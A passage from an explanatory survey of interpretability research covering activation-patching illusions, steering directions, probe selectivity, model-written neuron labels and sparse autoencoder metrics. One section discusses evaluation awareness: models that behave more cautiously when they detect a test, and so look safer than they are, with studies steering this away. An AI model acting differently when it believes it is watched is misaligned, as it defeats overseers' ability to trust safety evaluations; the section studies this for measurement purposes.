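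Model editing has largely stopped depending on the causal tracing that first motivated it. Researchers still develop locate-then-edit methods, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) studies their stability under successive edits, but people who apply these methods often use a default layer instead of locating one. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skips causal tracing and applies ROME at the layer that a software package preselects. Boglioni and colleagues also skipped tracing when they used AlphaEdit, and followed earlier advice to target early-to-middle layers. Given Hase and colleagues' regressions, skipping this step loses little. The default comes from experiments on short factual statements. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), such experiments leave open whether the same pattern holds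 for other kinds of learning, and the paper compares several kinds to find out.

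## Directions that steer a model but that it does not itself rely on

Wang and Veitch's trained edits changed a model's answers through attention heads that had no evident role in producing those answers. Similarly, adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even if the model doesn't use that direction when nobody intervenes. The risk of finding such a direction is greatest when an optimiser searches for it, because the optimiser can combine two parts that are unrelated in the model's own computation.

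### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, study a narrower version of activation patching, which copies only the projection on one direction. Let h_A and h_B be a component's activations on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The patch leaves everything at right angles to v at its value from B. It can change the output as intended only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction that the model uses to carry a concept meets both conditions. But v can also meet them if it is the sum of two directions that each meet only one. One of these, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, tracks the concept, but changing the value along it doesn't affect the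 output. The other, which they call dormant, hardly varies on ordinary prompts, although an unusual value would change the output.

Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and later layers read only the second number. The first number is then disconnected and the second is dormant. Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

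(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is 0 on both prompts, but the patch sets it to 1, which changes the output. Copying both numbers from A gives (1, 0) instead, so later layers still read 0. The component as a whole therefore does nothing to distinguish the two prompts, although a patch along one direction inside it has a clear effect. That direction involves both numbers, so patching along it turns a difference in the first into a change in the second.

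Such a patch can change the output exactly as a patch to the real mechanism would. Makelov and colleagues use a toy network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second number is always 0, so the output equals the third, which is x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 1 into x = −1 gives (0, 1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This is the correct output for x = 1, although the third number is still −1. Patching along (0, 0, 1), the direction the network uses, also gives an output of 1, so the two directions can't be told apart by their outputs alone.

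### Name positions and facts

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The signal has two values, so a single direction could carry it.

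They looked for that direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They searched in the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads but plays no known part in the task.

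They scored each patch by the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names:

fall = 1 − LD patched / LD unpatched

A value of 0% means no effect, and a value above 100% means the model now favours the wrong name on average. The table also gives the share of prompts on which the preferred name flipped.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
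|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer 8, direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removes almost half of the model's preference for that name. The disconnected part of this direction has no effect when patched alone, yet removing it reduces the direction's effect by more than two thirds. Removing the disconnected part of a direction in the residual stream makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights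 with random ones, so the effect does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

The MLP's second weight matrix, W, explains why such directions are easy to find. It typically has four times as many inputs as outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its input space are disconnected. A patch along v changes the layer's output by

(v·h_A − v·h_B) Wv

The disconnected part of v can supply most of the first factor, but only the rest of v contributes to the second. Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen wherever an idle MLP layer lies between two layers that pass information through the residual stream. The idle layer receives that information, so its hidden activations vary with the concept, and its output matrix can write almost any direction into the stream. Their argument is informal, and they demonstrate the effect in only two settings.

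Their second setting connects the problem to fact editing. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and searched for a direction in an MLP layer that, when patched, swaps one answer for the other. They found such directions across a range of layers. As before, the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the logits.

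Every such patch also has an equivalent edit to the weights. If u is the layer's hidden activation at the subject's last token, and d is the difference in projection between the two prompts, the edit is

W_new = W + d · Wv bᵀ, with b chosen so that bᵀu = 1

At that token, W_new u = Wu + d · Wv, which is the output of the patched layer. The change from W to W_new is a rank-one edit of the same form as ROME's, and in Makelov and colleagues' tests it changed the model's predictions almost exactly as the patch did. This gives a concrete reason why, as Hase and colleagues observed, an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. The edit can use an activation that identifies the subject to drive a pathway that is normally inactive.

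### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, and see these directions as discoveries about how a network represents information. They developed distributed alignment search, and Geiger is also an author of the paper they criticise.

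One of Wu and colleagues' arguments is against the test of removing a direction's disconnected part. In the toy network, the correct direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because the output does not change along (0, −1, 2). The correct direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is disconnected, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is not. When they patch along the second vector, they recover only 20% of the original effect, so the direction that the network uses fails the test.

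That figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to 1, it transfers the whole effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the loss, but it reduces it. Even so, the test can't identify the misleading direction in a network with a single output. The connected parts of the correct and misleading directions point the same way, so both pass after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the correct one. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional space. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part does not by itself make a direction misleading.

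They also question how large the effect was in the name task. They repeated the experiment and got similar numbers, with about 4% of answers flipped in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but they read the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit measure can show a large fall while the model keeps giving the same answers. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a fall of about 50%. In that example, though, the model is almost undecided to begin with. GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of 3.3, so cutting it nearly in half is a substantial shift even if it rarely changes the answer.

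Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. According to Wu and colleagues, a direction trained this way only returns the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on any other fact. Makelov and colleagues say that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But ROME is also fitted to one fact at a time, so this objection does not invalidate the comparison with editing.

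Both groups accept that MLP layer 8 hardly contributes to the name task on ordinary prompts. They disagree about whether a researcher who finds a direction there has made a mistake. It is not a mistake to claim only that the direction can be used to steer the model, but it is a mistake to claim that the model normally relies on it, and Makelov and colleagues' warning on that point is still valid.

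A patch that produces an activation no input could produce is not necessarily along the wrong direction. In the toy network, every input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x). The patched activation (0, 1, −1) does not have this form, but neither does (−1, 0, 1), which results from patching along the correct direction.

Steering can distort its own results by producing activations that the model doesn't normally produce. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop in the order of the week. When the researchers moved the activation from one day to another along the loop, the model's answers passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight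 line, as ordinary steering does, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint, words unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any day. The outputs along the straight line show how later layers handle these unusual activations, but little about how the model counts days.

### A good-or-bad direction in a maze

Some researchers describe steering directions in language models as representing pain, emotion or valence (how good or bad a situation is for whoever is in it). Such labels may affect whether people think a model's welfare matters. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what one of these directions tracks and whether the model relies on it.

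The model plays a text maze game with fifteen moves on an 11-by-11 grid. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points. In one version of each game, a message three steps earlier announces which tile the wind will reach. The other version has the same wind but no message, so the message changes what the model knows but not what happens. Li and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones, then tested it on mazes they had not used to compute it. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, and they repeated much of the work on three others.

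To find out what the direction tracks, they fitted it under one condition and read it under another. They scored each reading by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome has a higher projection than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The share of the signal that survives the change of condition is

retained excess = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

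In one comparison, the model received its score change as a signed number in the first condition and as a sentence in the second. In the other, it received the number in both conditions but had been given the announcement only in the first.

| Model | From number to sentence | From announced to unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
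| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |

(Gemma's figure is 1.61 because its original AUROC was only 0.579, so a small improvement has a large effect.) The direction transfers well between wordings, though less well from sentences to numbers. It transfers badly between histories, even though the same score change has just appeared in both. If the direction measured how good the outcome was, the earlier announcement should not have mattered.

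Edits to finished transcripts support the same conclusion. In games where the model was told only where it had landed, Li and colleagues swapped one sentence between the good and bad versions and left everything else unchanged. Swapping the announcement reduced the average good-bad difference, measured one turn after the wind, by 109%, slightly reversing it, while swapping the report of the landing reduced it by 18%.

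By the usual standard, the direction steers Qwen3-4B successfully. A bad announcement shifts the model's activation along it by about 3.4 units on average. Adding that shift in games without an announcement changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while none of eight random directions, each at right angles to the first and applied with equal strength, changed more than 1%. At six times that strength, the direction changed about half of all moves, and random directions changed 3 to 4%.

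An announcement of bad news changes about 41% of moves before the wind, and one of good news about 24%, so a push of natural size along the direction reproduces less than a tenth of the effect of bad news. To test how much the model relies on the direction, Li and colleagues removed it from games with an announcement. The difference between the model's moves after good and bad news was 0.313 before the removal and 0.303 after it. Removing a random direction left it at 0.314. Removing the original direction changed 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction, but it barely reduced the difference between games with good and bad news.

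The base model therefore responds to this direction but relies on it little, at least in the places tested. Li and colleagues intervened only at the token where the model chooses a move, and in at most three layers. The announcement remains in the text, so attention heads elsewhere can read it again. The result also varies between models. In Gemma, a similar removal reduced the good-bad difference from about 0.51 to 0.45.

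The model's reliance on the direction also grew with training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mazes by reinforcement learning, using a recipe published by Han and colleagues, and repeated every test. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the good-bad difference by 1.8% before training and by 19.3% afterwards. Part of this increase arose because the starting difference had halved, but the absolute reduction still grew fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. In predicting the points still to come, the direction's share of what a regression could explain rose from 3% to 38%. The announcement still mattered, since only 0.40 of the signal carried over to games without one, up from 0.24. These results come from one training run, and a second run with a different batch size and schedule stayed closer to the base model.

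### Directions that can be read but do not steer

In trained models, a simpler counterpart to the disconnected number in the two-number example is a direction along which a probe can read a concept, but which has no effect on the model's behaviour when added to its activations. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such directions in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. From step 1,000 onwards, a probe could identify the right answers in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answers with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from that of the random directions. In four, it made the answers significantly worse. Only one showed an improvement,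 which could easily be chance among 48 comparisons.

At step 1,000 the models' own outputs contained almost no information about the right answer, so the probe was probably reading something in the wording of the prompts that the models had not yet learned to use. The push was also small compared with the natural activations along the direction, which became up to 57 times larger during training, though Xun reports that stronger pushes had no greater effect.

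*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) draws on the behavioural economics finding that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled outcomes from open ones, including on new prompts. They then steered along it while the model chose bets of between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open", but if the direction controlled risk-taking, the two should have moved bets in opposite directions. When asked outright which kind of outcome a prompt described, the model was right 52% of the time, so it may have had little understanding of the distinction for the direction to control.

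*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) used a very small model, which allowed a more thorough search of steering settings. The researchers trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when an attempt fails. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered the model with probe directions, differences between average activations, and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely, varying the layer, token, strength and number of attention heads. In the comparisons that varied the number of heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the two settings that corrected 5 also made 4 and 3 correct answers wrong, respectively.

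Steering with correctness may not help because a signal that the current path is wrong does not contain the correct path, so strengthening or weakening the signal cannot supply the missing step. The model might use the signal to determine whether to backtrack even if altering it does not improve the model's performance.

A failure to steer can also mean that the researcher picked the wrong direction or the wrong layer. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages from people who shared a finished project and wanted either praise or criticism. A probe on layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B identified what the sender wanted every time, yet when the sender wanted praise, the model gave it without unrequested feedback in only 65% of cases. Steering at layer 24 with the difference between average activations did not help, but steering at layer 30 with the weights of a probe raised the figure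 to 98%. Kwon changed the layer and the method together, so it is unclear which one mattered. If Kwon had stopped after the first attempt, this would have looked like another direction that can be read but does not steer the model.

### Directions that overlap

A direction can also change a behaviour because it overlaps with a second direction the researcher did not intend to use. Adding αv to an activation changes its projection on any other direction w by α(v·w), so steering along v also steers along w unless the two are at right angles.

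This matters for experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave more cautiously when they notice a test, they will look safer in safety tests than they are. Several groups have therefore steered models against evaluation awareness and found that they refused harmful requests less often. The drop suggests that the models had refused partly because they suspected a test, but it could also occur if their beliefs about being tested played no role, since the direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with representations that act on refusal directly.

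Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the two explanations in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, using groups of neurons instead of a single steering direction. Suppressing the neurons most active when the model remarks that it is being tested also reduced refusals, even in answers that contained no such remark. They estimate that the remarks account for 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, and that a component shared with refusal accounts for about half. This estimate covers only one model, and it leaves open how much of the effect in the earlier steering studies came from overlap. Still, it shows that a fall in refusals after such an intervention is a poor measure of how a model would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

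### Tests that separate the cases

Adding a direction to the activations can have the same effect whether the model relies on that direction or is only steered by it. The next table shows the results of several tests on the component with two numbers, whose natural activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The last row is for a different component, which carries the concept in the second number, the one that later layers read, so its natural activations are (0, 1) and (0, −1). From the third column onwards, each entry is the change in the second number, starting from the run where the concept has the value 1.

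| Direction | Concept readable? | Add α times the direction | Remove the direction | Patch the whole component from the other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), disconnected | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), dormant | No | α | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2, a mixture of the two | Yes | 0.71α | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1), in the component that uses it | Yes | α | −1 | −2 |

The mixture looks like a direction the model uses on every test but the last. It even appears to pass the removal test, because removal is a kind of steering. Projecting out a direction v replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which is the same as adding v with strength −v·h. If v has a dormant part, the removal changes the activation along that part, which changes the output.

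Removing a direction is therefore more informative when it has no effect. Li and colleagues' result for the base model, 0.303 against 0.313, is evidence that the model does not rely on the direction at the sites they tested, although backup components may have compensated for the removal. Their result after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. The direction may have become part of how the model uses the announcement, or training may have made later layers more responsive to any change along it. They compared the removal with random directions at the same doses, but that control does not distinguish between these possibilities.

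Steering with random directions of equal strength tests whether any push of that size would have disturbed the model as much. The maze direction passes this test easily. The test can't rule out overlap with refusal, however, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 1/64, so random directions will almost always contain very little of the refusal component. A researcher who suspects overlap with a particular concept has to hold that concept's component fixed while steering, as Feng and colleagues did in their own setting.

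Patching the whole component exposes the mixture. In MLP layer 8, patching one direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the full activation removed none. This test does not help when the component is the entire residual stream, because replacing that always changes the output. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless recommend searching for directions there, because no signal can bypass it. That makes a misleading direction less likely but does not rule one out. The three numbers in their toy network are also the only route to the output, and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is still misleading.

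They therefore checked more than the final answer when testing the name-position direction in the residual stream. The heads known to send the signal write to this direction, and the projection onto it differs sharply between the two orders of names. The name-copying heads can also read most of the direction.

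## Scores that are meant to show what a component represents

The maze direction separated good outcomes from bad ones, but Li and colleagues found that it mostly tracked an earlier announcement, so "valence" would have been the wrong name for it. A name is a claim about what a component represents, and it needs its own evidence because a direction steers a model equally well under any name. Researchers usually support such names with one of three numbers, all of which can be high when the name is wrong: the accuracy of a probe, a grade for a label written by a language model, or a sparse autoencoder's training scores.

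### Probe accuracy

A probe's accuracy is the share of held-out texts that it classifies correctly. The probe has its own weights and can use them to memorise labels. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recover the word from the activation can label it correctly by memorising which part of speech goes with each word, even if the model has computed nothing about grammar.

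Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. The difference between the two results is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

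On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both labelled about 97% of words with the right part of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was about 26 percentage points and the other probe's was under 5. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer but clearly less selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

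Selectivity can reveal that a probe has memorised its labels, but not that it reads the wrong property. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and 90% of the harmful ones mention a weapon but only 10% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only mentions of weapons will classify 90% of requests correctly. If the researcher shuffles the labels at random, the same probe gets about 50% on new requests, so its selectivity is a healthy 40 points. It would still be wrong to call what the probe found a "harmfulness direction", because its accuracy falls to 50% on a second dataset where half of each group mentions a weapon. Xun's probes, which identified right answers almost perfectly before the models could produce them, had probably relied on wording in a similar way.

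A probe's accuracy and selectivity don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Elazar and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by removing the information. They trained a linear probe, projected its direction out of every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the resulting activations. A fine-grained property can take up hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many directions damages the model whatever information they carry, so the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions.

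Across properties, probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a property hurt BERT's word predictions. Probes easily find the beginnings and ends of phrases, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did, so BERT does use some of what such probes read.

Even a large drop in performance does not show that the direction represents what the probe is named after. In the weapons example, the procedure removes the direction for weapons, and if the model uses that direction for anything, its output will get worse. The researcher would then have good evidence that the model relies on the direction, but would still be wrong about what it represents.

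### Labels written by a language model

A probe requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and no list of properties, researchers usually work the other way round and let a language model propose a label for each neuron. Bills and colleagues set the pattern at OpenAI in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. One model sees passages on which a neuron fired strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label. A second step grades it. A model that has only the label reads new passages and estimates the neuron's activation token by token, and the score is the correlation

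score = corr(real activations, simulated activations)

Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model picks out the passages in which the neuron fires. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks fall where the neuron fired. Researchers report the judge's accuracy or its AUROC.

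A label can be too broad or too narrow, and these tests often miss both faults. If the label is a prediction that the neuron fires on every passage it fits and on no others, then

precision = passages that fit the label and make the neuron fire / all passages that fit the label

recall = passages that fit the label and make the neuron fire / all passages that make the neuron fire

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million passages, all of them about baptism, and a language model labels it "religion". The label fits those 1,000 passages and 9,000 others, so its precision is 10%. In a detection test, a judge uses the label to predict which passages the neuron fires on, given 100 on which it fires and 100 drawn at random from the rest. The judge gets the first hundred right and usually gets about one of the second hundred wrong, because only 9,000 of the remaining 999,000 passages are about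 religion. The label therefore scores over 99%, even though it fits ten times as many passages as the neuron fires on.

A test that uses only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly does not detect low recall. If a neuron fires strongly on passages about baptisms and more weakly on ten times as many passages about swimming pools, the label "baptism" will get a perfect score on this test, although its recall is 9%.

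In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL in the OpenAI project. They checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts that its label describes. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no causal effect on the concepts in the labels.

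The label also depends on which text the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in several datasets. Within one dataset the top sentences often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron had a different theme in another dataset. Arbitrary combinations of neurons showed the same effect. Part of the reason is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things. In a collection of programming questions, for example, the ten sentences that most strongly activate any neuron or combination of neurons will often look alike.

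#### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

All these labels describe the inputs that make a neuron fire. The neuron's effect on the output depends on a fixed vector, w, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. A label can therefore describe the inputs accurately without describing this effect.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose inputs and output suggest different accounts of what it represents. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatically generated description of when it fires does not mention John, so a researcher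 who relied on that description would have no reason to expect ablating the neuron to affect the name.

Shone and Dunlap looked for the opposite case, where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and found it in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for the study of single neurons, but it only concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron could never add two unrelated concepts at once and still serve a different purpose on each occasion, as the John neuron does.

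### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons so often fire on unrelated inputs, many researchers put their labels on something else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set:

f = S(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec f + c

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and there are usually many more of them than h has dimensions. The function S sets most entries of f to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. A common training objective is

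loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ|f_i|

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features. Researchers judge the result by the reconstruction error, by the number of active features per token, and by the recovered loss. For the last of these they run the language model with ĥ in place of h and measure how well it still predicts text:

recovered loss = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

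Here L is the model's prediction loss, and L_zero is its value when zeros replace the activations.

The recovered loss makes the SAE look better than it is, because the score compares it with zeroing a layer's whole residual stream, which ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 12, and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. The SAE then recovers 8.7 of the 9 points that zeroing adds, or 97%, but a 0.3 increase in loss makes a language model considerably weaker. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that running GPT-4 on the output of their SAE, which had 16 million features, raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

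None of these training scores depends on what any feature means. A researcher still has to label the features, and good scores are sometimes a reason to distrust the labels.

#### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues described one way this happens in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They looked for features that represent the first letter of a word and found some that seemed to fire on every word beginning with a given letter, but skipped some of those words for no visible reason.

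The gaps arise because SAE training penalises the use of features. Let a be the model's direction for "begins with S" and b its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "sand" the activation is a, and on "short" it is a + b. The table compares two small SAEs, the first of which has learned the directions a and b.

| Features in the SAE | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" | Reconstruction error | Penalty on "short" |
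|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | a and b | 0 | 2λ |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | a | (a + b)/√2 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer features and incurs a smaller penalty, so training pushes towards it. Its feature for "short" has absorbed the fact that the word begins with S. The other feature now fires on "sand", "silver" and "story" but not on "short".

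The label "begins with S" has perfect recall, because the feature fires only on words that fit it, but imperfect precision, because "short" fits the label and doesn't make the feature fire. A test that samples passages where the feature fires, plus random passages where it doesn't, will rarely include the word "short" and so will usually miss this. Somebody who ablated the feature to make the model ignore first letters could still see it use the first letter of "short", because a feature with a different label carries that information.

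#### Several sets of features with the same loss

In the absorption example, one SAE had a lower loss than the other. Two SAEs can also reach the same loss with different features. Suppose the activations lie along three directions at right angles, each equally common, and an SAE has room for two features. It can learn any two directions and miss the third. Each pair gives the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features, so only the random starting weights determine which direction is missing.

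Real SAEs have far more capacity, but the features they learn also depend on their starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that two runs shared only about 30% of their features. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentary on the field, different teams that mapped the same model found different features. It also describes how the labels became vaguer on closer inspection. For example, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

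A feature that appears in only one of two runs may still pick out something real in the model, as either pair of directions in the example does. But it depends on the SAE as well as the model, and the loss doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A simple check on all these scores is to compute them for a network that cannot have learned any concepts, because nobody has trained it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

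- the model as it was at the start of its training, before any learning;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix;
- the same, except that the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back, stay in place.

Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with newly sampled noise every time the token appeared.

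For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 64 features per dimension, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and perform the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the label scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across the layers, while the noise control's were close to 0.5, the chance level. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Recovered loss can't be used to compare them, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a single-layer model.

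The label score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately poor SAE, with two features per dimension and four active at a time. It did visibly worse on reconstruction and recovered loss, but its labels scored about as well as those of the other SAEs.

A random network can earn good label scores because it treats the same word in the same way each time. If an activation is a sum of word-like directions, x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

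Wx = (WD)z

This is a sum of different directions with the same few entries active, and an SAE can recover them as before. The network's non-linear parts make the argument less exact, but Heap and colleagues found signs in toy experiments that random layers preserve this structure and may even sharpen it. The noise control fails because no word has a consistent vector.

The features of the random networks are correspondingly simple. One, from the network before training, fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from the network with every weight randomised, fires on "Christian", with an activation of 22.1 in "Hans Christian Anderson" and 22.0 in "Christian leaders". Llama's label for it refers to proper nouns and strong associations with religion or technology. Someone who saw this feature in a trained model might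 well have called it a concept of Christianity.

What did separate the trained networks was how many different words a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, then

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but stayed lower in the random ones, without the same rise. Features in the random models that fired on many different tokens generally had poor label scores. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels.

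The individual features differ, then, but an average over 100 of them hides the differences. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. They also consider the view that the labels for the random networks are correct, because preserving the identity of a word is a simple computation that those networks perform. That seems right about inputs, since "fires on 'trainers'" is a true description in either kind of network. But a high score should not be taken as evidence that training produced a concept.

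In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data they built from known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The second result is more damaging because the true features were known, and the reconstruction score gave little sign that the SAE had missed most of them.

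### How many neurons have one main job

SAEs became popular on the assumption that single neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that assumption, withdrew his support for it on October 15th, 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that most neurons in modern language models can be understood as they are. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

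A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take. In many recent models, including Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

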